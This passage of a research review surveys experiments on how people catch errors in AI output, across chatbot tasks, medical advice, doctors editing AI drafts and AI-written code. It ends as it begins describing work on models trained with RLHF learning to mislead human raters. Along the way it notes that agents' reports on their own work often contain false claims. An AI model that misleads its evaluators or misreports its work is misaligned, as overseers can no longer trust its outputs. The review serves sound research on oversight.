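In all of these experiments, the participants' attention was on whether an answer was right. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people, recruited from two universities, something else to do. The participants had 15 minutes for each of three kinds of task, with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to make specific errors:

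- Participants ranked items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking and false reasons for it, for example that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited.
- They summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts, which a reader could find by comparing it with the article.
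- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot included 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices, that a web search would expose.

On the ranking task, people did worse with the misleading chatbot than alone, giving up some of the common sense that would have produced a better list. The study scored the other two tasks by counting the planted errors left in the finished work. It reports these scores as a spread across participants, not as an average detection rate, so it is more useful for learning how errors get through than how many do.

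The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and used software to group similar sequences of actions. While planning the trip, people who kept many errors pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing it. Those who kept few errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text. In the summary and the trip plan, some of the more careful participants read the task page before they turned to the chatbot, and several said they had a rough idea of their own to compare with its answer. In the ranking task, the more careful participants read the chatbot's answer and then finished the list on their own, whereas the others went back to the chatbot for one item after another.

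Some of the people who kept many errors had checked the summary. One of them wrote, "After a rough review, the summary content is basically consistent with the article." A rough review will usually miss an altered detail, because the summary as a whole does match the article. The generic checks in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed silent defects for a similar reason.

The patterns are correlations in a small group of mostly young people, and the time limit may have caused some of them. Participants had 15 minutes for a summary, so pasting and skimming may have been a sensible way to finish. The researchers had also told the chatbot to stick to its errors when participants questioned them, while real chatbots sometimes change their answers.

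That stubbornness mattered for one group of nine people in the ranking task. They paused over the chatbot's answer, typed and deleted questions, and asked it about points that seemed wrong, with questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" Yet they were among the participants who relied on it most. One reported discussing the disagreement with the chatbot and added, "it convinced me". In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, these people had the skepticism but not the verification, because they checked the answer only against the chatbot that had produced it.

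## Experiments with wrong medical and professional advice

Participants in most of those experiments lost nothing by accepting a false answer, but wrong medical advice can keep someone at home who needs an ambulance. Researchers can't let sick people follow bad advice, so they mostly use invented patients. Participants know that nobody will be harmed, so they may check less carefully than they would for a real illness, though they also have time and quiet that a sick person or a busy doctor may lack.

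### Lay people with a medical chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through one or two of ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

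The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action, given the whole scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

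Part of the loss came from information that participants left out of their messages. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Participants also left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on it.

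Based on those averages, participants dropped roughly 44% of the chatbot's wrong suggestions and 31% of its correct ones, assuming every condition on their final lists came from the chatbot. That is a signal detection d′ of about 0.3, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones. However, some participants probably listed conditions they had thought of themselves, and dropping a condition doesn't mean that someone judged it wrong.

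Some of the chatbots' errors were easy to see, such as when one conversation included both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Others were hidden from the user. For example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, and one got correct advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A user who saw only the second answer would have needed medical knowledge or another source to recognise the mistake. One participant explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have deliberately held back some details of the case and then used them to test the chatbot's suggestions, and a few steered the conversation away from mistakes.

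The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. A newer chatbot might ask better questions and lose less information in conversation, but high scores on medical exams would not show this, because the models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. Simulated users were also a poor substitute for real ones. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. A company that tests its medical chatbot this way could greatly overestimate how well it works.

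### How lay people judge wrong medical advice

People can often tell bad medical advice from good when asked to judge it. *But it sounded confident* tested accurate and inaccurate chatbot advice about various symptoms, written in a confident or tentative tone, with and without disclaimers. Participants generally trusted the accurate advice and often, but not always, identified the inaccurate advice as wrong. Accuracy affected their trust more than anything else in the experiment. People who reported low health literacy, who are probably less able to check the advice, trusted it slightly more.

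Participants tended to see the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative. This seems to conflict with the Steyvers group's experiment, in which people's confidence closely followed phrases such as "I am not sure". The blunter wording at the start of each answer may explain the difference. Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people wanted a second opinion.

Whether people trust AI advice more than a doctor's depends on how researchers ask. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites an MIT study in which patients often trusted AI recommendations more than those of clinicians, even when the AI was demonstrably wrong. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found the opposite bias when they showed 2,280 people identical advice and changed only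 the stated source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they believed AI had helped write it.

Both results can be true if people like the way AI writes but distrust text labelled as AI-written. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that supports this explanation. Its 1,455 respondents preferred AI-drafted replies to patients over doctors' replies whether or not they knew about the AI, but were slightly less satisfied when they knew. Two doctors had checked and lightly edited the AI drafts, so the experiment measured preferences rather than error detection.

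### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Many health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages for a clinician to edit and send. Biro and colleagues tested in 2025 how well this review works. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them as a typing error in a medicine's name, outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

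At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of them, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the doctor found the error.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. All but one of these doctors had just sent at least one message containing an error.

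The ketoacidosis case comes close to testing whether the effort of checking explains missed errors. The child's symptoms were in the message, any primary care doctor should know what they can mean, and the mistake could have been fatal, yet only five of the 20 doctors flagged it. Lack of knowledge or the effort of checking can hardly explain that, but the fact that no real child was at risk might. The draft's main fault was also an omission, which is harder to spot.

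Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This fits the prediction that reliable systems get less scrutiny, but the experiment did not vary how many drafts were wrong. The doctors also wrote no replies without AI, so some might have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis anyway.

In real clinics, doctors can ignore a draft and write their own reply, and they usually do. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received. In another live trial that Hu and colleagues review, 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. The doctors in the simulation may have accepted more than they would have at work. But a low rate of use doesn't show whether clinicians discard the drafts that contain errors or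 send them. In a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, also in the review, doctors judged that about 7% of the drafts risked severe harm or death if sent unedited.

### Doctors with deliberately wrong recommendations

AI errors can mislead even doctors trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Both groups could also use conventional resources. Three reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each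 doctor was in.

| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include three cases with unaltered advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, compared with 90% for the other group. So the errors misled many doctors but not most. Some never saw the errors, because consulting ChatGPT was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted it.

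The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between good and partly bad advice, not between partly bad advice and none.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a way to help doctors decide which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

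Rating each case can help doctors decide which recommendations to check. But the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and other models may recognise such errors more easily than those that language models tend to make. If all the models share a mistake, the rating will be green, giving the doctor another reason to accept it.

### Why wrong advice can be worse than none

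A study of skin disease shows what happens to a doctor's own judgement. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with the sources it cited, rated whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so CORA's mistakes were its own. Their counts, split by whether CORA was right, give this picture:

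| | Decisions | Doctor correct before seeing CORA's answer | Doctor correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When CORA was wrong, doctors would have done better without it. The reason is simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the chance that a doctor is right alone on a question that the AI gets wrong, and *s* the chance that the doctor keeps a correct answer after seeing the wrong one. If wrong advice never leads anyone to the right answer, then

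accuracy after wrong advice = a × s

Here that is 0.52 × 0.65, or 34%. The result is lower than *a* unless *s* is 100%, so any deference makes wrong advice worse than none. The exception would be if wrong advice made people think again and find the right answer, but this never happened in the 44 decisions where the doctor and CORA both started out wrong.

Doctors sided with CORA more often when they judged that a source supported it, whether CORA was right or wrong. When doctors were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they judged that at least one source supported it, and in 34% if they judged that none did. When doctors were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had found that genuine sources helped lay people reject wrong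 answers. The numbers are small, and the ratings may be partly a result of persuasion, because a doctor who has already accepted CORA's answer may read its sources more generously.

Studies of AI that reads medical images also point to harm. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from a systematically biased model. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians' accuracy fell below their baseline, to 61.7%. When explanations were added, accuracy was 63.9%, not a statistically significant improvement.

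### Gains from accurate advice

None of this means that doctors are worse off with AI overall. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, and it corrected 110 wrong answers while doctors abandoned 23 correct ones. Doctors' accuracy rose by about 16 points when CORA was right and fell by about 18 when it was wrong. If *w* is the share of wrong answers, the average effect is

(1 − w) × 16 − w × 18

This is positive as long as *w* is below about 47%, assuming doctors behave the same way whatever the error rate. This calculation gives all mistakes equal weight. If each error caused by bad advice did ten times as much harm as an error corrected by good advice, the limit would fall to about 8%, and CORA would do more harm than good.

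The flawed-advice trial needs a similar correction. Half of its cases contained errors, far more than a doctor would tolerate for long. If the loss were proportional to the number of errors, a system that was wrong in 5% of cases would lower scores by about 1.4 points instead of 14. Doctors may catch a smaller share of rare errors, but the total loss would probably still be small compared with the gains in other trials. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors in Pakistan with similar training scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources only.

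Other trials have found smaller gains. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 American doctors scored about the same with and without GPT-4. The medians were 76% with it and 74% without, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion. They did not do better than the AI alone.

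When doctors with AI do worse than the AI alone, they must be rejecting or overlooking some correct advice. In the CORA study, doctors who began with a wrong answer failed to adopt CORA's correct one in 61 of 171 cases. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to override algorithms, even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. Making doctors more suspicious of AI could therefore worsen their decisions.

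Experiments may also exaggerate how much doctors defer to AI in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with the notes of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two apart, which suggests that the doctors had not simply copied the chatbot's assessments. The comparison doesn't show what they did with the assessments that were wrong.

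### Lay people and professionals compared

The experiments don't show that doctors are reliably better than lay people at catching AI errors, despite their medical knowledge. In the cleanest comparison, psychologists in Spain gave doctors a test that they had previously given to lay people. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes how an AI classified invented patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment for a fictitious disease. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, yet the doctors judged it more effective for the patients whom the AI had classified as highly sensitive. They made the same mistake in a second experiment, in which patients recovered at the same rate without the treatment. Their results closely resembled those of the lay people.

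Doctors can't use their main advantage, knowing from experience what to expect, when a disease is fictitious. Experiments with fictitious diseases are therefore a fair test of whether medical training teaches people to check an AI against the evidence, but they don't show much about whether doctors catch errors about diseases they know.

Experience only partly protects professionals from wrong advice on familiar material. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and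 45.5%. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an AI's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement. The doctors who gain most from good advice may therefore also be the most easily misled by bad advice.

Comparisons across the other studies are much looser. Bean's participants told the chatbots' correct suggestions from wrong ones with a d′ of about 0.3. Where CORA and the doctor disagreed and one of them was right, the doctors rejected 65% of the wrong answers and 36% of the correct ones, for a d′ of about 0.7. But these doctors had given their own answer first and had sources in front of them, while Bean's participants had to draw the relevant facts out of a conversation. Biro's doctors caught only about a third of the errors in finished text,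 and nobody had asked them to judge its accuracy.

### Advice outside medicine

Most of this research is about medicine. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate tested legal or financial advice. The closest experiments used questions from the American law school entrance exam, gave management consultants tasks beyond the AI's ability, or asked people to choose a car.

In the car experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues compared traditional search with a search tool based on a language model, which occasionally gave incorrect product information. Blanchard and colleagues report that participants were more satisfied with the language model even when their decisions were less accurate. More specific guidance may do better than a general warning here too. Blanchard and colleagues also review an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tends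 to fail. This helped people verify errors and rely on the system more appropriately in all three fields tested.

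## Experiments with faulty code

Researchers can usually tell whether code is wrong by running it, and they can log nearly everything a programmer does to check it. Programming experiments can therefore show how often people miss errors and where their checking fails. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, with the billing function that ignored refunds, shows this in the most detail.

### An agent with planted defects

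Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. The interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when the work was unimportant, or after the system had done well for a while. Some knew at the time that they were checking less, and others realised it only when something went wrong. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

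The experiment had 36 participants aged 19 to 35, all of whom knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or building a waiting list. A coding agent wrote the function for each task. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Before they could hand in their work, it had to pass checks whose contents they couldn't see. They were told that these checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

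The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks, had a silent defect in two, and in the other two had an obvious defect that made the checks fail. Each task existed in all three versions, so a function that was correct for one participant was faulty for another. Participants did one task of each kind in the first round, saw how their solutions had done, and then did one more of each kind in the second round. The order of the three kinds varied between participants but was the same in both rounds.

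Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. They did much better in the second round:

| Stage reached on tasks with a silent defect | Round 1 (36 attempts) | Round 2 (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something that the requirements put at risk | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
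| Recognised what the evidence meant | 11 | 19 |
| Ended with the defect fixed | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, so the improvement came from better checks and better reading of the results. When the evidence was on their screen, participants misread it in four of 15 cases in the first round and one of 20 in the second. Once the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but the gains at the two earlier stages were not.

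The feedback between rounds probably explains part of the improvement. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks, failed one, and concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Everyone received the feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. Users outside a laboratory rarely get a list of the faulty outputs they have accepted.

### Checking the billing function

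The billing task shows why so many checks found nothing. The function should also have ignored cancelled charges, and the agent's version treated refunds in the same way. The amounts below are invented, but the logic is that of the task:

| Entries for one member | Correct total | Total from the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Charge of 50, cancelled charge of 20 | 50 | 50 |
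| Charge of 50, refund of 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Charge of 50, refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

Someone who tests only ordinary charges learns nothing about refunds, however many they try. The check in the second row is more thoughtful, because the requirements mention cancelled charges, but it misses the defect because the faulty function handles those correctly. In five attempts across all the tasks, participants tested a plausible risk that wasn't the one behind the defect.

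Either of the last two rows exposes the defect if the participant knows what the total should be. The refund of 50 is probably the better test because a balance that should be zero is hard to misread, whereas a total of 50 looks reasonable to someone who hasn't worked out that it should be 30. Participants who notice the defect must then repair the code, and in four attempts people recognised a defect but failed to fix it.

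Some participants left the checking to the agent. One copied the instructions into the chat and asked it to handle edge cases (unusual inputs on which code often fails), and another had it write tests and then ran them. Dissanayake and colleagues see some value in this, depending on whether the user understands what the tests cover. Yang and colleagues found that agents' reports on their work often contain false or unsupported claims, so an agent's assurance that it has checked its work is weak evidence. Another participant, working on a function that should have merged tags regardless of capital letters, noticed that the supplied example never tested capitals, tried them, and found that the function failed.

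### Differences between tasks

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show the current status of each machine | Keeps the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
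| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The hardest defect to find was in the class times, where the agent had used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" in one comparison. The mistake has an effect only when one class starts exactly as another ends, and a person may not think to test that case. Refunds, by contrast, are one of the three things the billing function has to handle, so anyone who tests each requirement will test them.

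Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class times task and 6.1 minutes on billing, so they didn't fail on class times for lack of effort. The researchers didn't expect the differences, since none had appeared in their pilot.

### Differences between people

Participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, compared with 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers. The trend is plausible, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Each participant had two silent defects to find, so the beginners fixed two in total. The correlation between skill and success was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). Even the advanced group failed to fix more than four in ten defects, although the functions were short and participants had the requirements in front of them.

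People who often delegated work to coding agents were not detectably more thorough or successful than people who seldom did. Frequent users may have had few chances to learn, because they learn about an agent's hidden failures only if those failures eventually come to light.

### Confidence and time

Participants were usually sure of their work when it was wrong. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts in which they missed the defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for defects they had fixed and 4.12 for those they had missed. After they learned that some of their solutions had failed, their average confidence on tasks with a silent defect fell only slightly, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second. Less experienced participants succeeded less often but weren't correspondingly less confident.

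Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People apparently have some sense of whether they checked more carefully than usual, but little sense of whether they checked enough.

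Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Finding and repairing a fault takes time, so this gap doesn't mean that another five minutes would have exposed the missed defects. Participants weren't typing for 62% of the time in successful attempts, compared with 43% in unsuccessful ones. They may have been stopping to read and think more in the successful attempts. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish successful from unsuccessful attempts.

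### The effect of a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected an obvious failure to make people more suspicious of what the agent produced next. Participants who encountered the silent defect right after a visible failure fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came between the two, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjusting for task difficulty. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly restores people's attention and that one success is enough to reduce it again.

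People who had not yet met a failure in that round fixed about 40% of their silent defects, which makes this explanation less convincing. The 50% success rate straight after a failure is only a little higher, and if the effect wore off, the rate should return to about 40%, not fall to 9%. Perhaps a correct result just beforehand makes people less careful, as Bainbridge's argument about reliable systems would predict. But only six people contributed to the 1 in 11, so the low rate could be due to chance. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

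The experiment has wider limits too. The tasks were short, the researchers wrote the defects, and a wrong bill would have harmed nobody. One participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a serious one more. Other conditions should have helped participants find the defects. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and participants had a written list of requirements and knew that researchers were recording them.

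### Earlier experiments with assistants

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), a study from before ChatGPT became widely used, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people programming tasks involving security. Some of them had an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure.

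The largest difference that later reviewers quote concerns SQL injection. A program is open to this attack if it builds commands in SQL, a database language, by pasting in whatever a visitor types, since an attacker can then type a command. The program works normally for everyone else, so the fault is a silent defect. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, 36% of participants with the assistant wrote code with this weakness, compared with 7% of those without the assistant.

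The main strength of Perry and colleagues' study is its comparison group, which showed that people made this mistake much less often without the assistant. Dissanayake and colleagues had no participants who wrote the functions themselves, so their experiment can't show how many of the defects people would have introduced on their own. But Perry and colleagues' figures aren't detection rates, which would require knowing how many insecure suggestions each person received and how many they rejected.

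Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect. In their experiment, people who wrote C code with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than those without one, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). The assistant in Perry's study ran on codex-davinci-002, a model that companies have long since replaced, so these results are better evidence of how people treat an assistant's code than of how insecure such code is now.

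Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. In a user study, participants overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time, so they noticed it about 61% of the time, close to the 63% of planted errors that Panko's students found when they inspected a spreadsheet alone. Participants still preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, because they were comprehensive and well written.

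### Judging one line instead of a whole program

Because reading a whole program takes so long, some researchers have proposed that people review something shorter, such as assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. If the AI writes assertions along with the code, a programmer could check those few lines and let the computer test the code against them. This works only if programmers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

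In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) report an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Participants saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it does and an assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect.

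Participants called 49% of the incorrect assertions wrong but only 26% of the correct ones, so they were not simply guessing. In signal detection terms, they had some ability to tell the two apart (a sensitivity, d′, of about 0.6) and a clear reluctance to call an assertion wrong (a criterion, c, of about 0.3).

In the hardest example, the function takes two lists and returns the items they share, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion seems to describe this, but if the first list contains a shared item twice, the assertion requires it twice in the result and fails on the correct answer. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion judged it incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

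Participants' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, much as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. They took 97 seconds on average to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to catch the mistake. Ten more programmers thought aloud while doing the same kind of task. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through an example that would break it. When they relied partly on intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

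Comments explaining the assertions did not help overall. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made people less accurate than complete comments did (p = 0.037). They also made people more confident than having no comment did. As in the factual quiz by Kim and colleagues, an explanation could reassure people without helping them find the error.

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience or knowledge of Python improved accuracy, which conflicts with the trend in the agent experiment. The tasks may account for this. Participants in the agent experiment could run the code, and skilled programmers may be better mainly at knowing which inputs to try, which helps less when judging a line by reading it. The trend in the agent experiment may also have been partly luck, since it came from 36 people, six of them beginners.

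### Does it matter that AI wrote the code?

Researchers can test whether people are less careful with AI's code than with a colleague's by showing them the same code under different labels. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code change. Some saw a correct change and others an incorrect one, labelled as the work of either a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but the code's complexity did. Participants accepted incorrect changes more often when the code was more complex.

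Experienced professionals seem to pay little attention to whether code is labeled as AI-assisted. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Each piece came with a note on whether its author had used AI. The note changed neither the engineers' ratings of the code nor the number of comments they wrote. They did, however, rate identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it supposedly came from a senior colleague.

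The study gives no detection rate, but when commenting was optional, some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers required later participants to make at least one. The engineers were unusually familiar with AI, with 98% of them using it to write code. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, which found that reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves rated engineers who used it as less competent.

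Programmers say they treat AI's work differently from a person's. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone reviews before they are added. They found that 61% said they required more evidence for an AI's pull request than for a person's. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI's change, compared with 19% who would block a person's.

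An eye-tracking experiment suggests how the survey and the experiments with labels could both be right. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 practitioners reviewed four files of code that people had written before AI assistants were common. Some passages carried a label saying a language model had generated them. Participants looked at the labelled passages longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. But their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length, which the researchers take to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether people found them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

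Telling people that AI wrote the code has helped in at least one case. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students checked and repaired code from a language model. Those who knew its source put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. These students had to repair the code, whereas Singh's participants could just accept or reject a change. A warning may help more when the task already requires people to examine the code in detail.

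### Slower acceptance and easier checks

Among students using code completion, where the AI suggests the next lines as they type, slower decisions were also linked to better understanding. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a completion tool that logged what students did with each suggestion and occasionally gave them an attention check. Students who accepted more suggestions did worse on these checks, and those who spent longer on suggestions did better. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that people who frequently pasted text kept more of a chatbot's errors. In both studies, careful people may work more slowly, so slowing everyone down might not make them more careful.

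A tool that does part of the checking may be more promising, because it reduces the effort required of the user. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes TiCoder, which uses tests to help programmers specify what they want and judge the code they get. A test shows a concrete input with its expected output, so the programmer can say whether that output is what they meant without first understanding the code. Participants who used TiCoder reported less mental effort in evaluating AI-written code than those who didn't. For the billing function, a test with a refund would have shown the user the case that most of the generic checks left out, but a test with only an ordinary charge would have passed and looked just as reassuring.

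## Experiments on harder tasks and more skilled checkers

In the programming experiments, some faults were much harder to find than others, but mostly by accident. Other researchers have deliberately varied the difficulty. Some made checking harder by making a model's wrong answers more convincing or by choosing a task that the AI would get wrong. Others tried to make it easier by giving people a second model that points out possible faults. Many participants in these studies were skilled, and some rated AI output for pay.

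### Training a model on human approval

Companies turn a raw language model into a chatbot partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers then adjust the first model to get higher predicted ratings. If raters approve of wrong answers that look right, the training rewards looking right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people then miss more errors. They used two tasks with known correct answers:

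1. In the reading task, a small language model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem.
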